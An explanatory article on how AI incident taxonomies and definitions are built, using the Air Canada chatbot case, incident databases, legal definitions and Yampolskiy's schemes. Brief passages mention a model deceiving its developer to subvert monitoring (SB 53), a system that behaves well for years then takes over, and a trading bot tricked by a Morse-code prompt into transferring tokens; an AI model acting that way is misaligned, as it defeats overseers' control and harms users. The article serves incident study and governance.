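# Classifying AI failure incidents: exhaustive catalogues or a few essential characteristics

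## What an incident taxonomy is for, and the two ways to build one

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system plays some part in harm to people, property or the environment. The harm may be a fatal crash, a wrongful arrest or a few hundred dollars lost on a plane ticket. Several organisations keep public collections of such events so that developers, regulators and researchers can learn from them. Each collection needs a way to decide which events belong together. Without one, nobody can tell whether a type of failure is becoming more common, or how many past cases a proposed safeguard would have prevented.

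An incident taxonomy is a set of defined categories with rules for assigning incidents to them. The person or language model that applies the rules is called the coder. People have built taxonomies in two ways. The first is to describe every incident by the same few characteristics, such as who caused it and whether anyone intended it, each with a short list of possible values. The second is to write a catalogue that aims to list every type of failure or harm, in which the coder looks for the entry that matches the incident.

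### Who keeps the records, and how many there are

At the AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in November 2020, human editors group press reports and other documents about one event under a numbered incident ID. According to the database's editorial guide, they record publicly documented allegations without deciding whether every factual claim is true, so many titles include "reportedly" or "allegedly".

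The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a largely automated monitor instead. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and passes on clusters of articles about AI. A small language model discards the clusters that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The monitor then takes a majority vote across individual articles, and relabels a supposed incident as a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a hazard. Another model uses three articles to write the summary and fill in fields such as harm type and country.

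A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), accepts submissions from the public and had more than 850 entries in 2022. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the repository's definition of an incident, which includes sudden public events that cause or could cause harm.

In late November 2026, the highest incident number on the AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers* page was 1836. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reported that the latest number at the end of July was 1618, after 148 additions in three months. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 18,935 entries, the newest dated 10 November 2026.

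The OECD and the AI Incident Database count entries differently, so ten times as many entries does not mean ten times as many harms. The OECD includes hazards as well as incidents, so a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years has its own entry. The AI Incident Database groups near-identical cases, which it calls variants, under the first one reported. The OECD's total is also unstable. It was about 17,629 when the newest entry was dated 14 September 2026, and about 17,048 when the newest entry was dated 16 September.

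Growth in incident counts over time is no easier to interpret. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. But editors keep adding cases to past years, and what they add depends on where they look. Atherton describes how reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election led him to search the local press there and work backwards. The resulting cluster of Kosovo incidents reflects his search at least as much as conditions in Kosovo, and he warns against treating such clusters as frequencies. The category totals of any taxonomy applied to these records therefore describe what editors collected, not how often each kind of incident occurs.

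### Harm, near miss and hazard

The collections also differ in how they classify events that harmed nobody. A hazard is a condition or event that could lead to harm but has not. A near miss is a narrower category, covering only events that almost caused harm. In August 2025 a Zoox robotaxi crossed into the opposing lane and stopped near oncoming traffic. The AI Incident Database lists this as an incident because its definition includes "near harm". The OECD reserves "incident" for events that directly or indirectly led to harm, so by its wording the same event would be a hazard if no harm followed. Legal definitions differ from both.

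### One chatbot answer, classified twice

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to the airline's bereavement page, which excluded claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights at full price and applied for the reduction on 17 November, but the airline refused. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found negligent misrepresentation. It rejected what it took to be a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

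The AI Incident Database records this case as *Incident 639*, a fairly typical entry. It has a title, a one-paragraph description, the date of the event, the alleged developer and deployer (Air Canada for both), the person harmed, and links to six press reports. It also has classifications that software produced using two taxonomies from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of AI risks from many sources. One taxonomy works by characteristics and the other is a list, so the record shows both approaches applied to the same event.

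Classified by characteristics, the case was caused by the AI, had an unintentional outcome, and happened after deployment. The OECD's *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024) lists a fourth characteristic, type of harm, as "Economic/Property" and "Reputational".

To place the case in the list, the coder starts from seven broad domains, among them discrimination, privacy and security, and misinformation. Misinformation is the third. Within it the coder chooses subdomain 3.1, "False or misleading information", one of 23 subdomains in the version that the database applies. (The version Sidhu and colleagues describe has 24.)

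Describing the bereavement fare case by its characteristics makes it comparable with every other case in the database, since every incident has a cause, a timing and an intent or lack of one, but it also makes the case hard to distinguish from many of them. In April 2026, a Waymo robotaxi reportedly drove into a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept into a waterway. A coder would probably give that incident the same three values as the bereavement fare case. Adding the type of harm would not separate the two, because a lost car and an overpaid ticket are both economic or property losses.

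The list records that the problem in Moffatt's case was false information, which the characteristics leave out. It also places the case near others with similar content, such as court filings with invented citations. But it doesn't record whether anyone meant to deceive, who lost out or how much. A lawyer who fails to check a citation and a customer who trusts an airline's website may share a subdomain, although the remedies for the two have little in common.

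Neither records that the correct policy was one click away, on a page the chatbot itself had linked to. This mattered to the tribunal because the airline had argued that Moffatt could have found the right information there. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. Someone designing a safeguard would also want this detail, which they could find only in the ruling or the press reports.

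The two schemes have similar numbers of classes. The three MIT characteristics have three possible values each, counting "other", which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible descriptions, slightly more than the number of subdomains in the list. The schemes differ in how they grow. Adding a fourth characteristic with three values would raise the 27 to 81, and coders would have to revisit every old incident. Adding an entry to a catalogue creates one new class, and coders need only revisit the incidents that might belong in it.

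### Cause and harm, observed and inferred

Two other distinctions are easy to confuse with the choice between characteristics and catalogues. The first is whether a scheme classifies causes or harms. Sidhu and colleagues treat this as the key difference among existing taxonomies. Both catalogues and sets of characteristics can classify either one, as the schemes available for the Air Canada case show.

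| Scheme | Sorts by | Form | Air Canada case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT causal taxonomy | Cause | Three characteristics | AI; unintentional; post-deployment |
| Goals, Methods, and Failures | Technical cause | Lists of system goals, technologies and failures | No classification on the record |
| OECD harm type | Harm | One characteristic, several values allowed | Economic/Property; Reputational |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Mostly harm | Seven domains, 23 subdomains | Misinformation: false or misleading information |

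The last row includes "mostly" because the MIT list mixes kinds of harm with sources of harm. "Misinformation" and "Discrimination & toxicity" are kinds of harm, but "Malicious actors & misuse" is a source. A scammer's deepfake could reasonably go under either "Misinformation" or "Malicious actors & misuse".

The other distinction is between an observed feature, which a report can show directly, and an underlying cause, the mechanism that produced the event. Moffatt's loss is an observed feature, documented to the cent. The underlying cause is unknown, and the tribunal noted that Air Canada gave it no information about the nature of the chatbot. The wrong answer might have come from a language model that made up a policy, or from a script written before the policy changed. Rewriting the script would fix the problem only in the second case. The OECD's machine-written explanation nonetheless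 attributes the harm to the system's "malfunction or erroneous output", although the ruling supports only "erroneous output".

Goals, Methods, and Failures, a taxonomy of technical causes, addresses this by having coders mark each label as "known" or "potential". But even a characteristic that looks observable can require inference. The MIT scheme classifies incidents by which entity is presented as the main cause, and the software labelled the Air Canada case "AI". The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so a coder working from the ruling alone could defend "human".

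### Overlaps and gaps

Taxonomy designers usually want every incident to fit exactly one category. This requires categories that are mutually exclusive, so that no incident is counted twice, and collectively exhaustive, so that none is left out.

Atherton's roundup of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 shows how a list can have both properties on paper. He sorts them into ten groups, each incident appears in exactly one, and the group sizes add up to 148. He describes these only as editorial groupings, and some incidents would fit equally well in another group. For example, a user reportedly tricked a trading bot into transferring $200,000 in tokens with a prompt in Morse code. Atherton files this under agentic systems and cybersecurity, but it would fit just as well under scams and fraud. The groups cover everything in the batch because he drew them up for that batch. The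 older Air Canada case has no obvious place among them, since the chatbot group covers self-harm, violence and dangerous advice, and the economic group covers pricing algorithms, hiring and layoffs.

Characteristics can overlap as well. The OECD's entry for Air Canada lists the industry as travel, leisure and hospitality. When Qantas, another airline, announced 850 job cuts linked to AI and outsourcing in November 2026, the OECD's software put it under "Mobility and autonomous vehicles". Anyone who counted airline incidents by searching just one of these industries would miss one of the two.

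The usual way to guarantee exhaustiveness is to add a residual category, an "other" class for whatever fits nowhere else. This makes the scheme exhaustive by definition, but readers learn very little about the incidents in that class. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether categories can be exclusive and exhaustive without becoming too coarse to be informative. They add that residual categories grow as technology changes. For example, if a scheme based on AI methods had been drawn up before the transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models, most incidents would now fall under "other". *Adding structure to AI Harm*, a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), instead allows new categories of harm to be added. This keeps the residual class small, but the totals from before and after each addition are no longer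 strictly comparable.

### The choice

The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies at once because, as McGregor (2021) explained in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, reasonable parties will have well-founded grounds for classifying the same incident differently. But people have to classify the incidents under each taxonomy. For the first one, a rotating group of Georgetown students coded every incident then in the database. By 2024, 214 incidents had labels under CSET's later harm taxonomy (*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, 2024). Sidhu and colleagues (2026) found that no taxonomy covered the full database in practice.

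A short scheme is quick enough to apply to every incident, but it may omit the risk-relevant feature, the one that would help predict whether an incident will recur, how severe it will be or what would prevent it. Suppose the feature that mattered in the Air Canada case was that the company let a chatbot state its policies without checking the answers against its own published terms. No combination of entity, intent and timing would record that. A catalogue could have an entry for this failure, but it would need entries for many others too, coders would have to know them all well enough to choose correctly, and the next new kind of failure would still be missing. The difficulty is choosing between the two approaches before knowing which features matter.

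## Deciding what the scheme must answer and what counts as one incident

People need different information depending on why they are classifying incidents. A lawyer deciding whether a company must report an event needs the type and severity of the harm and the legal status of the system. An analyst following a trend needs events counted the same way for several years and some measure of how much people used the systems. An engineer looking for causes needs technical details. A regulator or manager choosing a response needs to know who could have prevented the harm, and at what point.

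In the Air Canada case, the lawyer would look at the $650.88 in damages, which is almost certainly too small to trigger any of the reporting duties described below. The engineer would want to know whether a language model or an outdated script produced the wrong answer, though the legal duty is the same either way. The analyst would want to know how many fare questions the chatbot answered that year, but incident records have no field for that.

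CSET tells organisations that adapt its harm framework to study their data and set analytic goals before they define any categories. CSET itself has used different categories for different goals. Its taxonomy for tracking harm records whether harm occurred and of what type. To explain how harm comes about, CSET drew six mechanisms from the same database. These include misuse, cyberattacks and AI failures, according to CSET's *Key Takeaways From "The Mechanisms of AI Harm"*.

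### Why counts do not give rates

Uneven collection is only one reason why incident counts are a poor guide to trends. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes three things: how much people use the systems, how often that use leads to harm, and how readily anyone notices and reports the harm. As a formula:

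recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms that reach the database

The same problem affects comparisons between categories. Suppose, with invented figures, that a database records 40 incidents with customer-service chatbots in a year and 10 with robotaxis. Chatbots look four times as dangerous. But if people held 400 million chatbot conversations and took 5 million robotaxi rides, the database has one incident per 10 million conversations and one per 500,000 rides, so the robotaxi rate is 20 times higher. Now suppose that half of all robotaxi incidents reach the database but only one harmful chatbot answer in a thousand does. The true totals are then 20 and 40,000, which is one per 250,000 rides and one per 10,000 conversations. Chatbots come out worse again, this time by a factor of 25. (Even this comparison treats a ride and a conversation as equivalent units, and ignores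 how bad each harm was.)

The AI Incident Database's editorial guide warns researchers not to present the database's counts as comparative safety rates unless they have a defensible measure of exposure and clearly describe the coverage bias.

A scheme meant for measuring rates needs a field, such as the kind of system or the setting, that matches something for which usage figures exist. Companies count robotaxi rides, so an analyst may be able to find a denominator for robotaxi incidents. Nobody counts the occasions when an AI system could have misinformed someone, and the MIT combination "AI, unintentional, post-deployment" could apply to nearly any use of AI.

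### Starting from a monitoring question

Mengesha and colleagues designed their method to address this problem. The analyst writes a question and then checks which incidents match it, instead of sorting incidents into fixed categories.

The question has four parts, abbreviated as SORT: the subject at risk, the opportunity that exposes the subject to harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. In the worked example, the subject is conversations between US users and conversational AI systems. The opportunity arises when a user seeks support regarding suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the risk event occurs when the system encourages these or fails to discourage them. The timeframe is a calendar year.

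A language model then compares each record in an incident database with the question and labels it a full match, a partial match or no match. For a question about suicides by teenagers, the suicide of an adult in similar circumstances would be a partial match. Many partial matches and few full ones suggest that the question is too narrow. In a small check on two questions, the model's labels differed from those of human assessors about as much as the assessors' labels differed from each other. The model also estimates how many harms each record describes, because some records cover hundreds. Adding up the estimates for the full matches gives a lower bound on the harm.

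Next, the analyst estimates total harm and total exposure in two consecutive periods, using the best evidence available:

- Tier 1 is direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as vehicle crash filings.
- Tier 2 combines partial sources and proxies.
- Tier 3 is a plausible range from experts.
- Tier 4 is abstention, for cases where the range spans more than two orders of magnitude or the experts cannot agree.

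The weaker of the two estimates, harm or exposure, sets the confidence in the result.

Finally, the analyst divides harm by exposure and checks whether exposure and harm per exposure are rising or falling. If both rise, the label is "Escalating". If both fall, it is "Receding". If exposure rises but harm per exposure falls, it is "Mitigating", and if exposure falls but harm per exposure rises, it is "Concentrating". If the evidence cannot establish one of the trends, the label is "Unclassifiable". These labels apply to a whole question, while individual incidents are classified only by whether they match the question.

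For the self-harm question, Mengesha and colleagues found no direct count, so they worked at tier 2. OpenAI had reported that around 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. They applied this rate to the estimated US users of all chatbots and got about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. To estimate how many were harmful, they used OpenAI's figures on how often its models respond badly in such conversations, which they read as roughly 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that. This gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harm rose by about two thirds, but harm per conversation fell from 60% to 33%, so the label is "Mitigating".

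To allow for error, they ran a simulation that assumed each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. The results were 58.6% "Mitigating", 31.6% "Unclassifiable" and 9.8% "Escalating".

Even these odds are uncertain. The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by OpenAI's rate of bad responses, so the apparent improvement comes entirely from what OpenAI reported for its own models. OpenAI measured that rate on "challenging" conversations, but the calculation applies it to all relevant conversations and to every other company's chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that they apply it to other companies, and note that companion apps such as Character.AI are popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the high-profile suicide cases. If those apps improved less than ChatGPT did, harm per conversation fell by less than the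 "Mitigating" label suggests. The label also doesn't measure scale, and here it covers an estimated 1.6 million additional harmful conversations.

The method works less well for deliberate harm. Attackers don't announce their attempts, and failed attacks mostly go unreported, so the paper's questions on cyberattacks and deepfake scams both ended up "Unclassifiable". Mengesha and colleagues also say that the method will not identify new mechanisms of harm. Someone must know about a harm before they can write a question about it, so the method can't replace a scheme that helps people notice harms they weren't looking for.

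### The definition as the first classification

Before anyone can apply a taxonomy, they have to decide whether an event is an incident. This is itself a classification with two categories, and coders never see the events it excludes.

CSET's framework requires four elements: (1) a person, place or thing affected, (2) a harm that occurred (a "harm event") or had a reasonable probability of occurring (a "harm issue"), (3) an AI system, and (4) a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. The AI need not be the only cause, but the harm must be one that would not have occurred if the system had been absent or had behaved differently. CSET's example of an AI harm is a 2018 crash in Arizona, where a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian after its AI model struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians. CSET does not count a 2017 crash in Delhi, where a driverless metro train hit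 a wall, because the cause was that staff had failed to deploy the train's brakes after maintenance.

The second element covers events where nobody was harmed. CSET gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light because the sun's angle stops it from detecting the signal. If the car injures a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss. If the junction is empty, it is a harm issue, because the same fault could plausibly hurt someone later. CSET doesn't make these distinctions for intangible harms such as discrimination, because reports rarely contain enough detail to tell the categories apart.

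The AI Incident Database includes near harm but not the empty junction. Its guide also requires that something independent of the system prevented the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, while a robot that detects the fault and shuts itself down usually doesn't. This keeps routine shutdowns out of the database, but it also prevents researchers from using it to learn which built-in safeguards work.

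The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to harm. The definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote in full, lists four kinds of harm: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment.

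The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" follows almost the same list but sets higher thresholds. Harm to health, property or the environment must be serious, and disruption of critical infrastructure must be serious and irreversible. The similarity is partly deliberate, because the European Commission (2025) said in draft guidance on reporting that it seeks to align with the OECD's framework wherever possible.

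California's SB 53, a law on developers of the most advanced AI models, takes a different approach. It defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), or their modification or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk;
3. loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
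4. a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth can occur without harm. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, adopts the same definition. An earlier version of the act used thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

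| Definition | Threshold | Includes events without harm? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: incident | Harm or near harm | Yes, if harm nearly occurred |
| CSET: AI harm | Harm, or a reasonable probability of it | Yes |
| OECD: incident | Any of four kinds of harm | No; these are hazards |
| EU AI Act: serious incident | Mostly serious harm, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | No |
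| SB 53 and RAISE Act: critical safety incident | Four listed kinds of event | Only deception of the developer |

The legal definitions are narrower than the others in some ways but broader in other ways. If a developer catches its model deceiving it to get around monitoring, before any harm follows, the event may be reportable in California, but it is at most a hazard under the OECD's definition. The OECD lists the Air Canada case as an incident, but that case falls far outside California's definition.

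Excluding events without harm also requires coders to know whether harm occurred, and often they don't. In CSET's first set of classifications, shown on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, coders recorded harm in 41 of 100 incidents, a near miss in 15, and "unclear/unknown" in the other 44.

Sidhu and colleagues argue that disagreement over definitions is more damaging than disagreement over taxonomies. One database can use several taxonomies, but a legal definition determines what companies must do, and a company operating in several jurisdictions must satisfy all of their definitions.

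### When the EU reporting duty applies

Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. High-risk systems include those used in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and some that form part of regulated products. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other cases. It depends on the type of harm and not the underlying cause, so a scheme for meeting this duty needs a harm field with only a few values.

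It is less clear when Article 73 starts to apply. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier the Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU regulation amending the Act, entered into force. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Omnibus left the definition of a serious incident unchanged. However, it postponed most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III of the Act, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Those obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports, from 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

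On a literal reading, the reporting duty in Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, because the article is outside Chapter III and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Act's general application date still stands, except for provisions with their own dates. However, the duty binds only providers of high-risk systems, and AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, says that the provisions defining the high-risk framework are postponed. The duty therefore probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

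Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The AI Office will also receive some reports about other AI systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Mengesha and colleagues point out that nothing requires the EU's authorities to combine or publish these reports, and that the California and New York laws don't require public disclosure either. Public databases will probably have to keep relying on the press.

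### Where one incident ends and the next begins

People who agree on the definition of an incident can still disagree about how many incidents they are looking at. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes how this problem arose at the AI Incident Database. The database's editors had received at least nine reports about Israeli security forces using facial recognition on Palestinians at checkpoints, but none described a known misidentification. The editors could either leave the reports out or stretch the definition of an incident to include the system's mere existence.

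McGregor and colleagues proposed a second type of record, the issue, for an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. They hoped that companies would disclose more readily if a report did not presume that an incident had occurred. If a misidentification later came to light, the editors would open an incident. Any further misidentification by the same system would be a variant, which is an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as a known one. Each variant has the original's incident number plus its own. This saves editors from investigating every repetition separately, which matters when one language model can produce thousands of similar errors.

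The current guide keeps these three types. A lawsuit or a regulator's notice about a known event goes under the existing record. For a new event, editors judge whether the system, causes and harms are close enough to those of an existing incident to make it a variant. If nobody knows which system was involved, the guide recommends a separate incident with a link to the related one. Two similar chatbot errors may then count once if the press named the chatbot and twice if it didn't. The total therefore depends on an underlying cause that outsiders often can't establish.

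*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* groups the hard cases under four headings, one of which is time. Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefits fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm came into use. It is also unclear when the harm ended, since many of the children went into foster care. The database has a single entry for the scandal, so a yearly count includes it in only one year and gives it the same weight as one crash.

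Another is multiplicity, the repetition that variants are meant to handle. Repetition is hard to sort out when reports on crashes involving the same car model lack the technical details needed to distinguish the causes.

A third is harm to society as a whole. YouTube's recommendation algorithm allegedly showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the election, though it is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed. In 2024 the editors chose to record such cases as incidents. The 2026 guide appears stricter, and classifies studies that report a pattern without identifiable events as issues rather than incidents. If editors apply the new rule only to new cases, the number of recorded societal incidents could fall even if these harms remain just as frequent.

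The last is uncertainty that editing cannot remove. Logs may be lost, and nobody can observe whether a harm would have happened without the AI. The database's inclusion test depends on that question, so some uncertainty enters before anyone assigns a category.

The guide also allows the same harm to appear in two records. A disinformation campaign and a single deepfake within it can each have an entry if both are useful to people searching the database. That makes sense for searching, but anyone adding up the entries would count the deepfake twice.

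Counting harms instead of records avoids some of these problems, but the self-harm example shows that a few records can dominate the totals. In the AI Incident Database, Mengesha and colleagues' language model found two matching records for 2024, describing two harms, and 12 for 2025, describing between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Nearly all of the increase came from two composite records, one about an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and the other about harmful chatbot personas. The OECD's monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed composite stories and duplicates.

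## Building a scheme from a few characteristics

Designers who know what their scheme is for, and what counts as an incident, still have to choose which characteristics to record. Many taxonomy designers do this by intuition. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, reviewed 73 papers that proposed new taxonomies in information systems, computer science and business. They found that 30 of the papers did not identify the method behind their taxonomy, and they judged 24 to be essentially ad hoc.

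### Choosing, testing and stopping

Nickerson and colleagues instead propose a procedure for producing a list of characteristics, each with two or more values, such that every case has exactly one value of each. (They call the characteristics "dimensions" and the values "characteristics".) If the characteristics have k₁, k₂, …, kₙ values, the scheme allows k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ different descriptions.

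Designers begin with the scheme's purpose and derive from it a "meta-characteristic", a general statement of what all the characteristics must be about. For example, someone comparing computers by processing power would record processor speed and memory, while someone comparing them by how people use them would record the user interface. This stops designers from recording everything and hoping a pattern will emerge.

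The designers then choose stopping conditions and work in rounds. They can start a round from cases by taking a sample, looking for differences that matter for the scheme's purpose, and grouping those differences into characteristics. They can also start from ideas by proposing a characteristic and looking for cases with each of its values. Starting from cases is better when they have plenty of data but little understanding of the field, and starting from ideas is better when they understand the field well but have little data. After each round they check the stopping conditions.

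Nickerson and colleagues demonstrate this on mobile phone applications, which they classify by how users interact with them. They start with voice calls, messaging and mobile TV, and find two characteristics: whether the interaction is immediate, and which way information flows. After examining five more applications, they add a third characteristic (whether money changes hands) and a new value for the direction of information. After the fifth round they have seven characteristics. In the sixth they try three new applications, including ticketing, and stop because all three fit without any change to the scheme.

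Some of the stopping conditions are objective. The designers must have examined every case or a representative sample, and the last round must not have added, merged or split anything. Every value must have at least one case, and no characteristic, value or combination may appear twice. The other conditions are matters of judgement. The scheme should be concise, robust (able to tell cases apart), comprehensive, extendible and explanatory.

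The requirements that a scheme be concise and comprehensive are in tension. For conciseness, the paper suggests five to nine characteristics. "Comprehensive" can mean that every known case fits somewhere, which is easy to achieve with an "other" value. It can also mean that the scheme includes every relevant characteristic, so each feature that might matter makes the scheme longer.

Suppose a regulator wants to know what would have prevented each incident. One useful characteristic is whether the system caused the harm directly, as when a car hits a pedestrian, or a person acted on its output, as Moffatt did when he bought his tickets. The regulator might also ask whether anyone was monitoring the system, whether the company had tested it, whether users had seen a warning, and whether there was a backup. Ten such yes-or-no questions allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 descriptions. Cutting them to three would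 make the scheme concise, but might remove a question the regulator needs to identify what would have prevented an incident.

Nickerson and colleagues mention only the conflict between "concise" and "robust", and leave such conflicts to the designer's judgement. A clear purpose helps by ruling out irrelevant characteristics. It helps less when the purpose is to prevent future incidents and nobody knows which characteristics are useful for that.

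Following the procedure also doesn't guarantee quality. In *An Update for Taxonomy Designers*, Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues (2021) found that researchers applied the procedure inconsistently and often didn't make clear what they had done.

### Yampolskiy's eight pathways

The best-known AI schemes of this type derive from a matrix in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015), which classifies how an AI system could become dangerous. The matrix has two characteristics, timing (two values) and cause (four values), which give eight pathways. Its examples, many of them speculative, include the following.

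| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Someone designs malicious software | The designers give the system the wrong goals | Researchers obtain an unknown AI, for instance from an alien signal | A self-improving system develops its own goals |
| After deployment | A hacker reverses the system's objective | The system misinterprets a command | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware | A system behaves well for years, then takes over |

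*Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) notes that the matrix is meant to cover every path to a dangerous system, however likely or severe. A cosmic ray therefore has its own cell, just as a design mistake does. The matrix was not a tool for sorting incident reports.

Yampolskiy also concedes that most of the problems he describes would fit several cells, and that he put each in the most likely one. He calls the line between before and after deployment "very blurry" for a system that keeps modifying itself. The matrix therefore does not meet the requirement that every case have exactly one value for each characteristic.

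### Four characteristics and their codes

*Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) extended this work and applied it to dozens of reported failures. Scott and Yampolskiy considered Peter Neumann's earlier list of computer risks too broad in some respects and too narrow in others, and chose four characteristics instead. Each value of a characteristic has a two- or three-letter code.

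| Characteristic | Values |
|---|---|
| Consequences for individuals | Physical (CIP), mental (CIM), emotional (CIE), financial (CIF) |
| Consequences for corporations | Financial (CCF), cultural (CCC) |
| Consequences for communities | Financial (CYF), social (CYS), cultural (CYC) |
| Agency | Accidental (AA), negligent (AN), intentional (AI), malicious (AM) |
| Preventability | Trivial (PT), with some difficulty (PS), with great difficulty (PD), unpreventable (PU) |
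| Lifecycle stage at which the fault entered | Concept (LC), design (LD), development (LE), testing (LT), operation (LO), decommissioning (LG) |

Under the agency characteristic, a failure is accidental if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, and negligent if nobody foresaw it but somebody could have. It is intentional if someone caused it deliberately without meaning harm, and malicious if they meant harm. Scott and Yampolskiy warn against reading these values as legal terms.

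Scott and Yampolskiy apply the scheme to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses in the 1980s. They also apply it to the Flash Crash of May 2010, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by about 9% in a crash that lasted 36 minutes. They attribute the crash to trading programs that were poorly prepared for large volumes of malicious, strategically placed trades.

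| Characteristic | Therac-25 | 2010 Flash Crash |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | Physical, to individuals (CIP) | Financial, to individuals and corporations (CIF, CCF) |
| Agency | Negligent (AN) | Accidental and malicious (AA, AM) |
| Preventability | With some difficulty (PS) | With great difficulty (PD) |
| Lifecycle stage | Design, development and operation (LD, LE, LO) | Design and testing (LD, LT) |

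The codes make the two cases easy to compare. Both involved a design fault, but they differ in who lost what, in agency and in how hard prevention would have been. The codes leave out the mechanism, so a reader couldn't tell from them that one case involved radiation and the other a stock market.

The Flash Crash has two agency values, presumably because the firms that ran the trading programs did not foresee harm, while whoever placed the trades intended it. Two values are more informative than one, but they break the rule of one value per characteristic. Anyone who counts accidental and malicious failures will count this one twice. The scheme could satisfy the rule by making each consequence, agency level and lifecycle stage a separate yes-or-no characteristic. With preventability, it would then have 9 + 4 + 6 + 1 = 20 characteristics, more than twice the suggested maximum.

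Scott and Yampolskiy admit to "an unavoidable degree of subjective variability" in preventability and agency, which are half of their characteristics. For example, they code the fatal Uber crash of 2018 as negligent and preventable with some difficulty, but a Tesla crash, in which the car had prompted the driver to intervene, as accidental and preventable only with great difficulty. They do not explain the difference, and their definitions don't settle it, because the coder has to decide what a reasonable company would have foreseen and how much effort prevention would have taken.

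Even the coding of consequences varies in ways that are hard to explain. The Tesla coding includes a financial loss to a corporation and the Uber coding does not, although a fatal crash is presumably expensive for any company.

An incident's lifecycle stage depends on its underlying cause, which is often disputed. For the Uber crash, Scott and Yampolskiy say that the software treated the pedestrian as a false alarm because reacting to too many false alarms had made the ride jerky. They assign the fault to the testing stage. A coder who followed CSET's explanation, that the model handled jaywalkers poorly, might well choose the design stage.

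The scheme's stated aim was to simplify the choice of response to a failure and to help developers target their risk assessments. But the paper makes no recommendations for any category, so it offers no evidence that failures with the same codes need the same response.

### The MIT causal taxonomy

The MIT causal taxonomy, in which the Air Canada case is "AI, unintentional, post-deployment", is shorter. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, started from Yampolskiy's matrix, tried to code a collection of published AI risks with it, and changed the matrix until it worked. By the March 2026 version, the collection held 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

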